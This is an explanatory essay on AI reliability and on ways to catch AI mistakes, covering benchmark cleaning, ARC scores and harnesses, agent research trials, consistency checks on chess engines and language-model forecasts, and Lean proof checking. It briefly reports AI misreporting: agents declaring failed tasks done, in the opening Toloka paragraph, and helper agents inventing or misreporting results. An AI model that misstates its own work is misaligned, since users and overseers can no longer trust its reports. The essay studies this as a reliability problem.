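Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that models other than OpenAI's declared 28% to 45% of the tasks they had failed to be done. OpenAI's models did so less often only because they seldom declared any task done. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, so these figures need independent confirmation.

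### Simple questions with corrected answers

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and more heavily trained language models answered more questions correctly, but people still couldn't rely on them to get even the easiest ones right. Earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. The newer ones more often gave wrong answers that sounded sensible, and people checking the answers frequently missed the errors.

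Developers often assumed that the last few errors models made on old, easy benchmarks were due to faults in the answer keys. Vendrow and colleagues tested this by cleaning samples from 15 such benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and inspected it if at least one model's answer differed from the key. They corrected the wrong answers in the keys and removed the badly written questions. Some bad questions may have survived, because all the models could have given the same wrong answer as the key.

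The assumption was only partly right. On one set of school arithmetic problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after the cleaning. On a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0. In one of those questions, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets doing so "because it got full of ink". Most models answered that "it" was the pen, presumably because pens are usually full of ink, but the sentence makes sense only if "it" is the coffee.

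The best model, OpenAI's o1 at its high setting, got 0.75% of the questions wrong on average across five categories of text questions, while the worst got 11.09% wrong. On the three easiest sets of arithmetic problems, o1 answered all 421 questions correctly. That is progress since the models Zhou and colleagues studied, though a perfect score on 421 questions can't show that a model never fails. When n trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about

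3 / n,

which here is 0.7%, or one question in 140.

These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. But newer tests suggest that reliability improves more slowly than ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the paper behind Princeton's tracker, asks whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with changed conditions, can tell when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the tracker scores the consistency of its results as

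(2p − 1)².

An agent scores 1 for consistency if it always succeeds or always fails. One that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64 and has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Princeton found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of new models, while overall reliability improved only slightly. On GAIA, which consists of questions that take several steps to answer, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In customer-service tasks, the most common serious errors were wrong charges and refunds, which a customer would probably notice.

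### The ARC tests

The ARC Prize Foundation builds tests from puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In one of these tests, ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of a pattern and has to apply it to a new case. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 95.0%, according to OpenAI's own table. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize also measured a high score in July, 90.4% for Claude Opus 5.

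ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games, while the best model at launch in March 2026 scored 0.37%. ARC Prize later revised the best launch score to 0.50%.

Those scores make the models look slightly worse than they were, because they aren't the share of games solved. For each level that a model completes, it earns

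(human actions / model actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1% for the level, even though it completed it. The human standard was also demanding, since it came from the second-best of ten players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. People can solve every game, but that doesn't mean every person can.

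Scores rose quickly. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and in September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for Astra in the Standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% in another harness, the Provider Adapter. The table shows Astra's scores in both harnesses by how much it reasoned before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
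| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. OpenAI had noticed that this was important when it investigated in July why its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly. The harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

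At maximum effort, Astra fell 37.3 points short of a perfect score in the Standard harness, and switching to the Provider Adapter recovered 35.9 of those points. Astra therefore lost most of the points because it failed to carry knowledge from one move to the next, not because it failed to work out the rules or plan. People would also do badly if they forgot their thoughts after every move and had only their notes. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their earlier thoughts.

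A harness can also make a model look better than it is. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a hand-made harness that contained knowledge of that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out software made for the benchmark but accepts general memory settings that any customer can use. By that standard, 99.9% is a fair score for Astra. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this score isn't comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

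Someone watching a model repeat a pointless move can see the mistake whether the model or the harness caused it. The cause matters more for predicting how long the mistake will last, because a company can change a memory setting in an afternoon, while a fault in the model may need new training. Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels when run at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter.

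### Mistakes that experts saw in research papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research, which lacks the fixed rules and definite goal of ARC's games. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, so that the agents couldn't find the answers online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a particular kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with a $3,000 budget for using the model, plus computing credits for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

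The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed servers, except for one bug in the harness that the researchers had to fix. Nine of eleven people surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But both papers failed, with grades of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The graders found the errors easy to recognise. One agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data from the model's internal workings, found that none of them helped, and concluded that no such method could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proving a general claim by example. Someone who knew nothing about the subject might have caught that mistake. The other grader, David Africa, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it studied, which is harder to notice without knowing what a good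 selection looks like.

The agents had received many of the same criticisms before they finished. Each could send drafts for review to a separate copy of the model that saw only the paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance. Like Nguyen, it objected that six failed measures did not show that nothing would work. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better idea. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

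This is evidence against the argument that visible mistakes disappear, which assumes that a system will correct the errors it finds. Here the error went uncorrected even though it had been pointed out in writing and there was time and money left to fix it. The agents did better with simpler errors. The main agent caught all five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported a result.

The evidence is limited, because Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The researchers also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The AI reviewer never saw a good paper, so the researchers cannot tell whether it recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. But when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and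 OpenAI's harness, most of the failures recurred. This time the agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

More recent models also do poorly on some professional work. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents search a client's records and prepare tax work. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. An attempt must score at least 95% on a marking scheme to pass, so a failure may involve a small omission rather than a blunder. Surge, which designed the test, also sells data to AI developers.

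### Are easy failures disappearing?

On one reading of this record, developers are eliminating the easy failures. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 95% in about 16 months, and models went from below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 to nearly 100%, with the right memory settings, in six months. New tests that models fail are also getting harder to write. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* argues that the old approach of writing short text questions that are easy to mark, and on which experts beat machines, no longer works. It recommends relaxing one of those conditions, for example by testing vision, and accepts that such tests take more time and money to make.

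The other reading is that people find new failures as fast as developers fix the old ones. ARC Prize designs each version of its test to measure the gap that remains. Kirgis and colleagues mention an experiment at Epoch AI in which leading models kept notes on a complex board game and still failed to improve after 30 attempts. In 2026, Epoch paid 15 people to play a game of this kind and allowed them up to 60 hours each. Such a game is much harder than counting letters, and most people wouldn't call it easy.

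Fixing the cause of a mistake matters more than raising the score. Opus 5 seems to have improved less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, whose format was public before Anthropic developed the model. It stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. The test's creator thinks this is consistent with the model having trained on similar games, though the results can't prove it.

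In Toloka's study, a new version of a model tended to fix failures on tasks that the old version sometimes got right. But when the old version failed a task consistently, the new one still failed it 93% to 99% of the time. If that holds more widely, upgrades will remove random slips first and leave the faults that people can learn to predict, much as voting among identical copies does.

Benchmarks can't show how often models fail easy questions, because their creators choose questions that models get wrong. Suppose a team writes 10,000 questions that people find easy, and a model fails 200 of them. If the team publishes those 200 as a benchmark, the model scores 0% on it, despite answering 98% of the original questions correctly. A later model solves 180 of the 200 but fails 100 questions that the earlier model got right. Its benchmark score is 90%, but accuracy on all 10,000 questions has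 risen only from 98% to 98.8%. The benchmark exaggerates both the original weakness and the improvement. It does prove that the model gets some easy questions wrong, which is enough to refute the claim that it makes only mistakes humans cannot see.

How often people see such mistakes also depends on how much they use the systems. Suppose an agent makes one obvious slip per 100,000 actions, or about 30 in 3 million. If the next version slips a tenth as often but people use it a hundred times as much, it makes about 300. A user who watches 5,000 actions by the first version has only about a 5% chance of seeing a slip, and may reasonably believe that the problem is solved, even though a newspaper could print a new example every week. To show that an agent slips no more than once in 100,000 actions, a tester would need about 300,000 actions in a row without a slip, far more than the few hundred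 questions in a typical benchmark.

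## Finding mistakes when no human can judge the answer

To count an agent's mistakes, people have to be able to tell a mistake from a sound action. Often nobody can do this for the hardest work given to AI systems. Even then, people can sometimes show that a system has made a mistake, but every method misses some kinds of mistake.

### Mistakes at the limit of ability

Every system has tasks that are too hard for it, and people tend to give better systems harder work. An essayist who expects even a superintelligence to make mistakes uses the term "incompetence gap" for the difference between what a system attempts and what it does reliably. The gap closes only if the system turns down every task it hasn't mastered. Otherwise, each improvement moves the gap to harder tasks.

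Suppose tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 100, and people can judge answers up to 55. One system is reliable up to 50 and attempts tasks up to 60, so people can judge half of the range in which it fails. A later system is reliable up to 80 and attempts tasks up to 90, so it fails over an equally wide range, but people can't judge any of the answers there. Real systems don't fit a single scale this neatly, and some fail at tasks far below their limit, as KataGo did with ring-shaped groups of stones. People can often follow a solution they could never have found, which raises the limit of what they can judge.

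The essayist argues that skill comes mostly from trying things and failing. People can write down what they learned and spare others the same failures, but a system that attempts something radically new has no such record. One critic replied that existing data may already contain much more know-how than anyone has extracted, so a very intelligent system could do some new things right the first time. That seems likely for a new bridge and less likely for a new kind of physics experiment.

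Another critic expected mistakes to disappear almost completely at some extreme level of intelligence, because the system would test its plans in simulations. A simulation can have millions of identical parts, such as atoms, that all obey the same few rules. It has far fewer numbers to estimate than a model in which every part is adjustable, so it needs much less data and should work better in new situations. The system could then use its simulation of atoms to build a simulation of molecules that needs less computation, and continue up to cells, people and the world.

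This is a good reason to expect fewer mistakes, but every simulation that saves computation leaves something out, and small errors can grow. If an error in a forecast doubles every day, then measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely makes the forecast useful for only ten more days, since 2^10 is about 1,000. The critic also made an exception for systems smarter than the one running the simulation, because simulating such a system would amount to building it.

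The essayist doesn't think people would recognise a superintelligence's errors, and on this point agrees with those who expect a very capable AI to make only mistakes that humans cannot see. The essayist considers a superintelligence more dangerous for that reason, since it might kill people by accident as well as on purpose. But the essayist expects earlier systems to be impressive and still get a lot of things wrong in public.

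Human graders become less useful as a system approaches the point where no human can judge its answers. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines testing chess programs in 1970 by having grandmasters grade their moves. The grades would have ranked programs well for decades, but by the late 1990s grandmasters would sometimes have given winning moves low grades. Chess players avoided this problem by having programs play one another. A program that plans cancer treatment has no opponent to beat, so its testers need other evidence.

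### Answers that cannot all be true

A consistency check tests whether several answers from one system can all be true together. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that a certain law will pass this year and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it won't. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%, so at least one is too high by 10 points or more. A person can see this without knowing anything about the law, though the check doesn't show which figure is wrong.

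People can even improve on these forecasts without knowing which one is wrong. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the law passes, the system's penalty is

0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52.

If the law fails, the penalty is the same. Someone who replaces both figures with 50% gets a slightly lower penalty in either case, 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. A system with this fault is therefore not epistemically efficient relative to a person who sees both of its answers.

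In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr state the general rule. A tester looks for questions x₁, x₂, … with a known relation between them, which means that their true answers y₁, y₂, … must also stand in some relation:

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) must hold.

If the system's answers violate a condition that correct answers must satisfy, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a forecaster who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

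### What the checks found in chess engines

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela, which was searching 400 positions per move. Leela rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The researchers used four checks:

- Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling should not change its value.
- Swapping the two sides' positions should not change the value for the player to move.
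- A forced move, where only one move is legal, should leave the value unchanged, since the player has no choice.
- The value should stay about the same after Leela's own recommended move.

For the first check, they generated 200,000 random positions and compared each with seven rotated or reflected versions. For each of the other checks, they used 400,000 positions from master games. The table shows how often Leela's values differed by more than a given amount.

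| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large differences occurred in only 0.09% of the 200,000 positions, but that is still about 180 positions. If Leela gives the same position two values that differ by 0.5, at least one of them is wrong by 0.25 or more. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

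The paper says that a chess novice could recognise such blunders. A novice can see that a position and its mirror image should have the same value, but may not know which value is wrong, or why. Each answer could therefore still contain a mistake that no human would recognise by looking at that answer alone.

A longer search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Searching eight times as many positions cut failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. If that trend continued, cutting them by a factor of 100 would take between 160 and 6,100 times as much search. The researchers also looked for bad cases deliberately, using a program that repeatedly altered the positions on which Leela was least consistent. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. As with KataGo, whose weakness was also found by deliberate search, random testing made the system look more reliable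 than it was. Stockfish, too, failed every kind of check at least occasionally.

An engine can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. For example, an engine that judged positions only by counting pieces would put Black 29 pawns ahead in the Penrose fortress and White 29 pawns ahead after the sides were swapped. The two evaluations are consistent, so the engine would pass that check, but both positions are drawn. People catch this mistake because they understand the fortress. In a position nobody understood, a consistent error of the same size would go unnoticed.

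### Forecasts and legal judgments

Most forecasts can't be checked until the event has happened or failed to happen, but they can be checked against each other at once. In 2023 Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They asked for the chance of an event and of its opposite, and they asked the same question in different words. They also asked for quantities that can only move one way, such as the men's 100-metre world record in five different years. The last check used Bayes' rule, which relates the probabilities of two events A and B:

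P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A).

Both sides are the chance that A and B both happen, so they must be equal. The researchers scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and called scores above 0.2 strong.

| Check | Strong inconsistencies, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong inconsistencies, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Same question in other words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that move one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
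| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In the first check, the example of 60% and 60% scores exactly 0.2, and GPT-4 gave a worse pair of answers about one time in nine. Its higher rate of 58.8% on Bayes' rule isn't comparable, because the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides. If one side were 9% and the other 14%, the score would be √0.05, or about 0.22, which would already count as strong.

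To measure chance variation, the researchers asked the identical question four times. Chance explained less than a fifth of the strong inconsistencies in the rewording check. They then told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong inconsistencies between an event and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between differently worded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. So training a model to pass one check may make it look more coherent than it is, and testers would need to keep some checks secret from developers.

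Courts pose a similar problem, because lawyers and judges often disagree about the right decision. The researchers trained a small language model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and tested it on 500 cases. When they reworded a randomly chosen fact, only predictions close to 50% changed. But when they reworded the fact the model gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions changed.

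They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse and asked again. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but changed its decision when the record was worse. One suspect would have got bail by committing an additional crime. Anyone can see that something is wrong with these answers without deciding whether the suspect deserved bail.

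These language models are now old, and their failure rates are little guide to the models of late 2026. GPT-4 was already more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on all four forecasting checks. The method is still useful because the tester doesn't have to be better than the system, but it still has limits. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes the first two checks perfectly but gives people no useful information. The checks also depend on forecasts not affecting what they predict. A widely trusted prediction that a bank will fail may cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money.

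### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can do more than check for consistency, because a complete proof establishes that its conclusion is true. But people can't always check a proof. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and still could not certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to check it by computer.

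Lean, a programming language that dates from 2013, is one of the tools that mathematicians now use for this. It treats a mathematical statement as a type, or kind of data, and a proof as a program that produces data of that type. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for instance, someone writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and shows that

2m + 2n = 2(m + n).

If someone writes 2(m − n) by mistake, Lean rejects the proof, however plausible the surrounding argument sounds. It also rejects a proof with a mistake on page 900, even if no human has finished reading it.

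On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of those without could contain errors.

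Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits experts with detecting the error. Either way, a mathematician can recognise a wrong sign once they reach the line that contains it.

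Only about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae. If each of the 372 families had one main result, about 216 results would lack a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant and only one had a formal proof, as reported in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

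Some of the remaining errors may stay hidden because nobody wants to read the papers. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Experts who studied such a paper for long enough could still find a simple mistake in it. But if a system writes hundreds of papers faster than people can read one, most of the mistakes that humans could find may go unnoticed for years.

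OpenAI has made other claims that outsiders can't check at all. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### What a proof checker cannot establish

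Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematicians intended. For example, "Every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof because there are no even primes above 2. Someone who saw only that the proof had passed might wrongly think they had learned something about primes.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a study of one model's work on a hundred conjectures, calls this kind of problem the "transcription gap". When a conjecture needed geometry that Mathlib, the shared library on which most Lean proofs build, could not yet express, the researchers wrote the missing facts into the formal theorem as assumptions. The proof then shows only that the conclusion follows if those assumptions are correct, and the researchers list them so that readers can judge them.

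Some gaps are easier to find. Lean lets people mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", and it has a command that lists every axiom, or basic assumption, on which a theorem depends. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that the records for ten results OpenAI published in August 2026 list no unfinished steps in the principal theorems. It says people still have to assess separately how those theorems relate to the published papers.

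OpenAI's best-known proof shows why that connection matters. In September 2026 it announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. It published a paper with a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, compared the two and found that they did not match. In Lemma 8.6, an intermediate step, the Lean version proves a weaker statement than the paper does. The Lean code also often places stronger conditions on the functions involved, so those lemmas apply to fewer cases.

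Hansen doesn't think the mismatch is likely to be fatal. Hindustan Times reports that he believes the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. In that case the theorem is true, but Lean has not checked the argument that mathematicians are reading. If they reuse Lemma 8.6, they are relying on a step that could still be wrong.

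A proof checker also can't help with questions that nobody can state formally. For example, there is no Lean theorem for whether a treatment plan is good for a patient. At best, someone could prove that the plan meets a list of written conditions, but people would still have to decide whether the list was complete.

### One AI checking another

Developers often use one AI to check another's work, because an AI can read anything that people can write down. The checker sometimes misses mistakes that a formal proof would catch. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper, had already been through several AI reviews when its author asked GPT-5.6 Sol on 31 July to write its proofs in Lean. The next day, the attempt exposed gaps in two of the arguments that none of the reviews had found. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired the gaps and kept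 working for a week. The Lean proof was still unfinished on 9 August, when a comparison with the manuscript showed that two parts of the main theorem relied on assumptions that the paper didn't make.

The same model wrote the informal repairs and the formal proof, so it could evidently understand the gaps. The reviews apparently failed because nothing required them to cover every step, whereas Lean doesn't accept a step until someone has filled it in.

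*KAPPA* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its language-model agents read the proofs in a published statistics paper, look for steps that don't follow, and use Lean to settle the doubtful ones. In a test on three papers whose errors were already known from published corrections, it found the error at the right step each time. One of the three statements was false, and the other two were true but had gaps in their proofs. For one proof, it also established the exact range of a parameter, from 2 to about 2.58, in which the printed argument fails.

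There were no false alarms, but a method with a true success rate of only about 37% would still get three out of three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). For one of the papers, the researchers knew the correction when they chose which results to examine, and they describe that case as a weaker test. People had already found all the errors.

False alarms can be a serious problem when errors are rare. If 5% of papers contain serious errors, and a checker flags 80% of those and 10% of the sound papers, only about 30% of its warnings are right. An expert could still save a great deal of time by reading the flagged papers first. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's new results, it called at least one of the high-profile ones "a serious hallucination". Without an expert's verdict, nobody can tell whether the result or the criticism was wrong.

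A checker misses more when it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Copies of one model have the same faults, as the majority voting example showed. Models from different companies may also share many faults, because they learn from much of the same text. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their research experiments with a model from another company, most of the failures recurred.

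Models' mistakes may also overlap more as the models improve, even if the models do not otherwise become more alike. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, of which 20 are so hard or misleading that both give the same wrong answer. Each model also makes 180 random errors on the other 980, and about 33 of those fall on the same questions by chance. The second model therefore fails on about 53 of the 200 questions the first gets wrong, or 27%. Two better models still fail on the 20 difficult questions, but each makes only 20 random errors. The second then fails on about 20 of the 40 questions the first gets wrong, or 51%. The better models make far fewer mistakes, but each can catch a smaller share of the other's.

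This is only arithmetic, and the result depends on the 20 difficult questions staying difficult. Developers could test whether it happens in practice by recording how often two models give the same wrong answer and comparing successive generations. But the test would work only on questions whose answers they already know, and models might share more or fewer mistakes on questions that nobody can judge. A few cases like the algebra paper aren't enough to tell.

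Human experts can also miss mistakes at first. In February 2026, OpenAI submitted attempts at ten research-level problems to a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* reports that one attempt had seemed likely to be correct until experts and others criticized it.

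### Waiting for the outcome

People can eventually check many answers against later events. Manheim asks what would happen if an AI system could detect a cancer on a scan where no human could see one. Suppose doctors find cancer in 40 of 1,000 scans, and a program flags the same 40 and 10 more. Judged by the doctors' readings, the program has raised 10 false alarms and looks less accurate than the doctors. If doctors can diagnose cancer in eight of those 10 patients a year later, the program was right about at least eight, but only someone who follows up the patients will find out.

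The same follow-up could reveal mistakes that no doctor would have recognised on the scan, if there are enough similar cases and the results arrive soon. A forecast about 2035 can't be scored until 2035, when the model that made it will be long out of use. People may never get to apply what they learn from a one-off decision, such as whether to build a dangerous new technology.

Sometimes there is no outcome to check. Manheim points out that if a system recommended a treatment that doctors thought harmful, they would reject it. Because no patient would then receive the treatment, nobody would learn whether the doctors had avoided a mistake or missed a better treatment.
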